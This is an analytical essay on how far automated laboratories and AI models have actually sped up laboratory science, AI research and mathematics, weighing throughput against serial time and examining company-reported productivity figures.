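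A robot that runs all 168 hours of the week can do about four times as much handling as a person who works about 40 hours at the same speed. Rock-Torcivia (2025) writes in *Is your lab up next for automation?* that an automated laboratory can do a person's week of work in under two days. The gain is much smaller when the experiment itself takes most of the time. Suppose a reaction takes 20 hours, and setup and measurement take another three. A person can start one round each working day, or five a week. A robot can complete about seven, so it is only 1.4 times as fast.

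More robots would not shorten a 20-hour reaction, and better software could only reduce the number of cycles. According to R&D World's *The self-driving lab*, a single synthetic biology project can require hundreds of cycles of design, building, testing and learning. Two hundred cycles with a 20-hour reaction in each would take at least 167 days, even if the robots never failed.

### Twenty rounds in six months

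SAMPLE took only about nine hours per round. Rapp and colleagues gave it 34 pieces of DNA that could form 1,352 different enzymes, and ran four copies of the software separately. Each copy tested three enzymes a round for 20 rounds. All four found enzymes at least 12 °C more heat-tolerant than the six natural ones they started from, after testing less than 2% of the possibilities. One copy found heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7, while another took until round 17, because small measurement errors at the start led the copies to search differently.

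At nine hours a round, the robots could have finished all 20 rounds in one to two weeks, but the project took just under six months. Shipping delays stopped it for two and a half months, and much of the remaining time went on equipment downtime, robot malfunctions and restocking. About 9% of the experiments failed, probably because the robots mishandled liquids.

Nobody ran the same search by hand, but Rapp and colleagues estimate that similar experiments would take people 6 to 12 months, so SAMPLE was at most about twice as fast. They think better planning could cut SAMPLE's time to two months, which would make it three to six times as fast as people. Running without interruption would make it more than ten times as fast.

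Part of SAMPLE's potential speed comes from making proteins without living cells. The robots made each protein in three hours from the contents of broken-up cells. When the team later checked the four best enzymes by a standard method, they had to grow bacteria overnight twice. An automated laboratory can therefore avoid a slow biological step if a faster substitute exists, but the substitute may give different results. The team's tests confirmed that all four enzymes tolerated heat much better than the best natural one, though by a smaller margin than the robots had measured.

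The search was also fairly easy. Scientists already understand heat tolerance well, and for some kinds of test, an existing high-throughput method could have tried all 1,352 enzymes. People chose the goal, designed the pieces of DNA and worked out a test that the robots could perform. Rapp and colleagues consider working out such a test the greatest barrier to using SAMPLE for other protein functions.

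### Thirty thousand experiments in six rounds

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger project on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-up bacteria. The extract needs DNA, energy sources, salts and many other ingredients, and the best mixture is hard to predict. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a standard fluorescent protein, and robots at Ginkgo's Boston laboratory tested them, as Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

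Each plastic plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Robots filled the plates, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the mixtures glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes interpreting them, and designed the next round. Over six months, the project completed six rounds with 29,527 different mixtures, or about 36,000 including other tests.

The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 baseline that Smith and colleagues calculated from results Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford published in 2025. The best mixtures also produced 27% more protein per litre. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

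GPT-5's share of the saving is harder to determine. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the baseline cost. The standard procedure fixed the amounts of both below baseline levels, and GPT-5 chose the other ingredients. Lower spending on those other ingredients accounted for $34 of the $276 saved per gram. Much of the rest came from using less extract and DNA and from the higher yield. GPT-5's recipes probably helped raise the yield, but people had also improved the extract.

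The largest improvement came after the third round, when people simultaneously switched to a new DNA design, prepared the extract differently, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and the paper behind the baseline. Nobody ran a second search on the same robots with a human expert or simpler software choosing the mixtures. The comparison is also between Ginkgo's measurements and another laboratory's published ones. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Yellowstone Public Radio reported on it.

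Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and tested by hand how well the machines dispensed them. They diluted some chemicals because the first results varied too much. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates were unusable because of fundamental design errors. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with nothing but two sugars.

SAMPLE and the Ginkgo project show the difference between throughput and serial time:

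| | SAMPLE | GPT-5 with Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Successive rounds | 20 | 6 |
| Designs tested in each round | Up to 12 | About 4,900 on average |
| Main time needed for a round | 9–10 hours | 20 hours for the reaction |
| That time for all rounds | About 8 days | 5 days |
| Actual length of the project | Just under 6 months | 6 months |

The Ginkgo project tested more than a hundred times as many designs as SAMPLE, but it could learn from earlier results only five times. Running many tests in parallel is useful when researchers can list the possibilities in advance, but it helps less when they need one result to choose the next question. After the second round, for example, GPT-5 ranked the new ingredients it had suggested and the team ordered the ones it could buy, so GPT-5 could not try them until the third or fourth round. AI research has the same difficulty when one training run depends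 on the result of another.

The reactions in both projects could have been done in days. Most of the six months went on getting plates through the machines, fixing problems and waiting for supplies, so there may be a lot of room to speed up experiments that take hours. The last three Ginkgo rounds took two months, down from four for the first three. There is much less room to speed up an experiment on ageing mice, because most of the time is spent waiting for the mice to age.

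### Faster reactions and longer procedures

PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University, works with much quicker reactions. It makes nanoplatelets, sheet-like crystals a few billionths of a metre thick that can emit light. Researchers wanted bright ones without lead, which is toxic. They chose the starting materials and the goal, and software varied the amounts, temperature and reaction time. Each reaction ran in a tiny droplet moving through a tube, where instruments automatically measured the light it emitted. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes on average, and found the brightest nanoplatelets of this type so far.

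Small droplets make this pace possible because they use little material and heat up quickly. The university says human-led work can take years to find a handful of promising materials, but it doesn't compare the laboratory with people doing the same 120 experiments. NC State's *Speeding Up Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar claim for Rainbow, another NC State laboratory, which can run up to 1,000 experiments a day. Milad Abolhasani, who leads the work, compares one day of Rainbow's experiments with about seven years of published research on quantum dots, tiny crystals used in television screens. Researchers spent part of those seven years working out which crystals to study and how to make them at all, so Rainbow began with much of the work already done.

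AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automates longer procedures. Its AI agents search the literature, choose chemicals, plan the steps, write code for the instruments and analyse the results. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* ("How far can AI work in the laboratory?"; Nakamura, 2026) describes a test in which AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA. It converted the data into a DNA sequence, made and stored the DNA, read it back and recovered the data without errors. This took 11,382 instrument operations. People still restocked chemicals and maintained the machines.

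The difficult part of building AutoDNA, a Chinese AI laboratory, was coordinating more than 20 types of equipment, each with its own commands. The team gave the AI agents a common way to control the equipment, and the software tracks which machines are free. According to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), the resulting paper in *Nature* reports that AutoDNA ran several procedures at once 3.2 times faster and matched the yields that experts had achieved in making DNA with enzymes. Better scheduling raises throughput by keeping machines busy, but each chemical step still takes its usual time.

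Automation didn't speed up publication much either. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described what appears to be the same laboratory in July 2025, about 16 months before the *Nature* paper came out. The team may have run further experiments in between, but many automated projects take less time than that.

### What the A-Lab made

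The A-Lab in Berkeley makes inorganic materials from powders. *How to accelerate the inorganic materials synthesis* explains that the lab plans experiments using calculations, recipes from the scientific literature and its own earlier results. Robots mix the powders, bake them in furnaces and identify the product by X-ray diffraction, which shows how its atoms are arranged. If the product isn't the intended material, the software proposes another recipe.

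In 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had worked on 58 target materials in 17 days, more than three a day, and had made dozens of new ones. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The team later corrected the paper, as Sisson (2026) recounts in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*.

A new crystal can be hard to tell from a known one. As with some of GNoME's predicted crystals, two similar metals may turn out to be mixed at random, as in a known material, yet give an X-ray pattern much like that of a new, ordered crystal. If the automatic analysis confuses the two, the known material is counted as a discovery. An expert may take longer to find the error than the robots took to make the sample, so a laboratory that makes samples faster than people can check them mainly adds to the backlog of unchecked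 samples.

The dispute shows why the number of materials made per day is a poor measure of scientific progress. The A-Lab's hundredfold speed describes how quickly it repeats experiments, not how quickly it makes discoveries that other chemists accept. The dispute doesn't show that the robots were slow or failed to make anything.

### How researchers measure acceleration

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed studies that compared software-guided experiments with another way of choosing them. They use a measure called the acceleration factor:

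acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the software needs

The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same target. If the target is any recipe among the best 1%, a laboratory that picks recipes at random needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one. Software that needs 12 for the same chance has an acceleration factor of about 6.

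The median factor in the review is also six, with a range of 1.3 to 100. The factors tend to be higher when there are more ingredients and settings to vary, because random choices then rarely find good combinations. The software's best result usually beats the best random result by the widest margin after 10 to 20 experiments for each setting varied, and the margin then shrinks as random choices catch up.

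Most of the studies compared the software with random choices, although human chemists don't choose at random. In one comparison with people, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and the software needed 10, a factor of 1.3. Another study compared software with 50 expert chemists trying to improve the yield of a reaction with many settings. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, but the software overtook them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

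Many of the factors also come from simulations that use old data or computer models instead of new experiments. The factor of 100, for example, came from a simulated search for metal films that combine good conductivity with a low manufacturing temperature.

The acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments, so a factor of 6 doesn't mean that a project takes a sixth of the time. If each experiment takes a day and the software needs each result before choosing the next experiment, its 12 experiments take 12 days. A laboratory with 69 reactors could run all 69 random experiments in one day. The software would save chemicals but take 12 times as long. Laboratories can compromise by testing a small batch in each round, as SAMPLE did.

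*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that researchers can also inflate a reported speed-up by counting machines running in parallel as faster work, using an easier test, or leaving out the time people spent setting up. The reported speed-up can then rise while the laboratory produces fewer confirmed findings for the same resources.

The Ginkgo project's robots used an easier test, searching for mixtures in plates with 384 tiny wells. Reactions in small tubes, which get more oxygen, produced far more protein. The mixture with the lowest cost in tubes made 3.04 grams of protein per litre there but only 0.29 in the plates, where several other mixtures did better. People had to retest the promising mixtures in tubes by hand.

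### Work that is hard to automate

Robots are most useful when a laboratory repeats the same procedure many times. Ashu Singhal, president of the laboratory software company Benchling, told R&D World that experimental work falls into rough thirds. One third is repetitive enough to automate fully, another is worth sending to outside laboratories, and the last consists of one-off experiments that may never justify the cost of automation. If each third took the same amount of time and the repetitive part became instant, the work as a whole would go 1.5 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. If the outside laboratories also returned results instantly, it would go three times as fast.

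Setting up a robot for a new procedure can take longer than doing the experiment by hand. Kasat writes in *Scientists Must Leverage, Not Compete with, AI Systems* that weeks of reprogramming can cancel out the time saved, especially in laboratories that often change their methods. Ginkgo Bioworks writes in *What is an autonomous lab?* that many robots sit unused because their makers optimised them for one or two procedures. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) also blame limited scope, along with equipment that doesn't work well together, for holding back the first generation of automated laboratories.

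Cloud laboratories are highly automated and run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. One company, Emerald Cloud Lab, says a customer can process 46,620 samples a year, about five times the 8,880 in a traditional laboratory. But *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* reports that technicians still do the tasks that are too hard or not worth automating, and that customers find it difficult to see how someone handled a sample or why an experiment failed.

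Breakdowns reduce the benefit of running a lab overnight. When a rack jams or a powder runs out in the A-Lab, the robots can't always restart themselves. The system then messages a graduate student, who can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed, as Sisson describes. If nobody can fix it remotely, the robots stay idle until morning.

Automated laboratories must also pay for materials. Rapp and colleagues estimate that one 20-round search with SAMPLE costs $5,200, or about $87 for each enzyme tested, mostly for DNA and chemicals. Smith and colleagues likewise say that materials cost more than staff in an automated laboratory. Running ten times as many experiments would therefore cost nearly ten times as much in materials unless each experiment became smaller or cheaper.

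Most of these laboratories work with liquids, powders or cell extracts, which robots can handle in standard containers. Animals need daily care and vary more than chemicals do. Faster bench work can make animal testing a worse bottleneck. *Autonomous Nanomedicine* describes a device that can mix 1,000 to 1,200 formulations of drug-carrying particles an hour. Researchers could test only a small fraction of these formulations in mice, and each mouse would take as long as before to respond.

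### The builders' reply

Builders of automated laboratories argue that many of these limits come from old equipment. Ginkgo puts each instrument on its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track moves samples between carts. Staff can rearrange the carts for a new procedure. The company wants scientists to describe what they want to measure and leave the movements to software. Medra, another company, says its robots can operate more than 75% of the instruments that scientists already use. If such systems work as promised, one-off experiments would become much cheaper to automate. The Ginkgo project didn't test whether this would happen, because GPT-5 chose mixtures for a procedure that people had already written.

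Smith and colleagues predict that within a few years automated experiments will increasingly replace traditional laboratory work. They work for OpenAI and Ginkgo, both of which would benefit from that change. Singhal expects people to keep working at the bench because so many experiments are one-offs. He also has a commercial interest, since his company sells software to those people. In a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, only 1% of life-science professionals said AI was valuable in the laboratory itself. The survey measured present use, so it is weak evidence about what newer systems could do.

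Lila Sciences has raised $235 million to build what it calls "AI Science Factories", according to R&D World. Periodic Labs, a start-up whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says automated laboratories can give AI the experimental data it lacks, including results from failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish. These are the companies' aims, not measurements of how fast their laboratories work.

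Periodic Labs' argument is stronger than a claim about speed alone, because training data don't have to come from successive rounds. A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments at once could build a large, consistent archive even if each experiment took as long as before. Such an archive might supply training data for another field, as the Protein Data Bank did for AlphaFold. Smith and colleagues say their project produced almost 150,000 data points, enough to support reinforcement learning. But those data mainly describe mixtures for making one protein. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six reached levels detectable by a standard laboratory method.

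## What has sped up so far in AI research, mathematics and laboratory science

Automated laboratories have increased the number of experiments far more than they have shortened projects, and figures on AI's effect in other fields need to be read with the same care. AI can greatly increase the amount of work people and machines do in a field with much less effect on its finished results, such as software that people use, proofs that mathematicians accept or drugs that work. Doubling the number of results also doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

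### AI research

Nearly all the figures on AI research come from the companies that do it. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. That is a fair point, but it means developers measure their own work, sometimes with their own products.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared software) in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures measure activity, and lines of code measure it crudely, since a good engineer sometimes fixes a problem by deleting code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is now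 the constraint, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a broader measure that covers research tasks as well as code. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that AI at least collaborated closely in more than 90% of the work, and that none of it had reached AL5.

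Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI evaluate work done by AI is risky.

Anthropic has nevertheless reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work. If that work had taken 26% of the time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. AI's share of the work can also rise without any speed-up, for instance if Claude takes on extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

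METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check. METR had unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about it.

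OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interpreted OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat, which would mean that the company's newer models had not become clearly better at the work that matters most for a software intelligence explosion.

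The best evidence on how faster coding affects software output comes from outside the AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Under Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding would produce 30% more releases if coding originally took a little over a third of the time needed for each one. AI research differs from most software projects, but it also has slow steps after the code is written.

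### Whether AI speeds up AI research enough to keep accelerating

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, including Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, estimates how much AI must raise research productivity for the feedback to sustain an acceleration without more chips or staff. The paper measures AI's abilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past trends, software that is about 15% more efficient adds one point. The paper also assumes that 15% more research effort eventually makes software 15% more efficient. Each new point must therefore make research at least about 15% more productive.

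Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time AI did not clearly help engineers, and one trial that year found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is well below the 15% threshold. Reaching 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain.

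Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Workers' own tasks are also only part of research, so a gain on those tasks speeds up research as a whole by less.

The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that *r*, the returns to research effort, is 1. Cunningham and colleagues get this value by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The threshold falls to between 8% and 13% with the central estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues use, 1.2 to 1.9. If research effort still triples but efficiency rises tenfold a year, as another estimate they cite suggests, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% a point would be enough to exceed it. The conclusion that feedback is too weak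 therefore depends as much on how fast software improves as on how much Claude helps.

The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the benefit of each point has probably been growing. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun but could begin soon.

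Faster progress wouldn't by itself show that AI is amplifying its own progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this amplification with a number much like the one epidemiologists use for infections, where an outbreak grows only if each case causes more than one new case. In its model, amplification can start before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be fast without amplification, for example if a company buys many more chips.

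### Mathematics

Mathematics has no laboratory, and AI's scores in it have risen faster than almost anyone's estimate of its effect on AI research. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a test that Epoch AI built from research-level problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

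The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections explain very little of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, removing them would have raised the 5% score to only about 9%.

FrontierMath problems have answers that their writers already know, so a perfect score adds nothing to mathematics. OpenAI's manuscripts are closer to finished results. In October 2026 the company published 722 of them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, all from a model it had not released. Many include proofs written for the proof checker Lean, and OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

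If checking each of the 722 manuscripts by hand took a specialist two weeks, checking them all would take one person about 28 years. Lean removes most of that work, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and judge whether the theorem is interesting. Until mathematicians have done this, the count mainly measures activity. It also doesn't measure how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving, because a few important theorems can matter more than hundreds of minor ones.

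AI's direct contribution to results is easier to see in mathematics than in AI research, because a correct proof is itself a finished result.

### Does cheap checking decide the order?

AI research is usually expected to speed up first because its results can be checked quickly and its advances help build better AI. Mathematics also has quick checking, but a new theorem in number theory does not normally improve the next AI model. AI has still advanced very quickly in mathematics, so quick checking on its own seems to be enough for a field to benefit early.

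Cunningham and colleagues also think rapid progress is more likely to come first in "narrow" abilities, on tasks such as software, games and mathematics where a computer can verify the result. In their example, AI might solve famous mathematical puzzles and find new materials through computational chemistry while messier fields move slowly. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports a similar view from the Google economist Mihai Codreanu, who points out that in computational fields the whole research cycle can take place on a computer.

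The evidence from AI research itself is more mixed. AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, where each attempt gets a score, but they often fail at complex debugging. The success at optimisation fits the idea that easy checking matters, but the debugging failures fit it less well, because a repair is often easy to test once someone has found the fault. Finding the fault seems to require abilities that practice with quick scores has not yet produced.

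Mathematics also differs from laboratory science in that it needs no materials or equipment, and a written proof contains nearly everything another mathematician needs to know. AI companies have also put a lot of effort into mathematics. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes them as using proofs to advertise their models' scientific ability. A better test would compare two laboratory fields with similar data and investment but different costs per experiment.

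Easy checking also can't explain the progress in mathematics without AI research. Mathematicians got better AI because developers built better general models, so AI research had to advance first. But it did not have to become much faster than before. Software efficiency doubling every six months, together with more chips, might have been enough to take AI from 5% to 97.6% on a test where extra ability could be used immediately.

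### What scientists report from the laboratory

The broadest study of how AI affects scientists' work is *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by MIT FutureTech, Google DeepMind and Google, which sells AI. It draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists said they used some form of AI every day.

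Some researchers estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that would mean doing the same work in about 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. This is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but neither figure comes from timing people at work.

About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. We would expect these answers if thinking and experiments are complements. But according to Gamble, only about a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Most must therefore have had a different constraint, and better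 robots would not help all of them.

Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and that 46% spend more than a quarter. To check a prediction about what a protein does, a biologist may have to run the experiment. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the highest share of their saved time on checking.

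Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, so the survey may include too many frequent AI users, which would probably exaggerate the time saved. It had no comparison group of similar scientists working without AI. The team also did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, although Codreanu told Gamble that he suspects many are worth considering. A laboratory's backlog can grow because it has more good ideas or because AI makes mediocre ones easier to write down and harder to dismiss, and more bench space would lead to discoveries only in the first case.

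Scientists may also be spending the saved hours on less ambitious work. Most said AI had broadened research in their fields, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own research. Hao, Xu and colleagues had already found a similar narrowing across science in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024).

### Tests and claims at the bench

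A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from other differences between people who use it and people who don't, which surveys can't do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI language models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted the same biology tasks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025.

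Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is about four people versus five, so the difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

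Although OpenAI's o3 beat the experts on written virology questions, AI help in this trial did not clearly turn novices into competent laboratory workers. The trial is weak evidence about professional science, however, because trained biologists already have the manual skills that the novices lacked and might gain more from advice about which experiment to run. The models also date from mid-2025, and AI advanced a great deal over the following year. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed even a fairly large benefit.

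Individual discoveries are harder to assess because AI companies and scientists can disagree about who did what. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. If the group's account is right, most of the work may have come before Claude's contribution. Estimating how much time Claude saved would require knowing what the group had already established and how soon it would have completed the remaining steps without AI.

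Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* lists other promising claims from 2026, including progress on food allergies, neurodegenerative disease and the design of fusion reactors. The essay is very optimistic about the next few decades, but it calls these examples "very minor, preliminary efforts". Companies choose which successes to announce and seldom say how many projects failed, so a list of successes can show that AI sometimes helps, but not how often or how much it speeds up the average project.

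In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned a much-cited study of AI in laboratory science, saying that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. The 2024 study, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an MIT doctoral student, reported that more than 1,000 scientists at a large company's materials laboratory had received an AI tool at randomly chosen times, and that they discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents after getting it. Neither the study nor its withdrawal is evidence about whether AI speeds up laboratory science. But estimates that relied on the study have lost that support, and the field has no credible study of that size.

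### When carry-over would become visible

By late 2026 there was no good public evidence of a large, sustained increase in the pace of AI research, so nobody could yet observe how far such an increase would carry over to other sciences. Recent progress in mathematics shows how much a field can gain from better models, but not what would happen if models improved ten times as fast.

In laboratory science, publication delays make any effect of AI even harder to see. Hebenstreit and colleagues found that biomedical projects take an average of six years from start to publication. At that pace, a paper published in late 2026 began in late 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and a project started with 2026 models would be published in 2032. AI may shorten some stages of a project, but the lack of a visible acceleration in the 2026 literature is only weak evidence against a later one.

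The growing backlogs in the survey suggest that better models may add more hypotheses than confirmed findings. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help laboratories choose which hypotheses to test, but says it will be hard to weigh an easy experiment of modest value against a costly one that might matter much more.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might become very good at improving its scores on AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at learning in new environments or judging which problems are worth pursuing. In that case, faster AI research would do little for biology. But they also suggest that an AI system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples. Such a method would be especially valuable in a laboratory, where each example can take weeks to produce.
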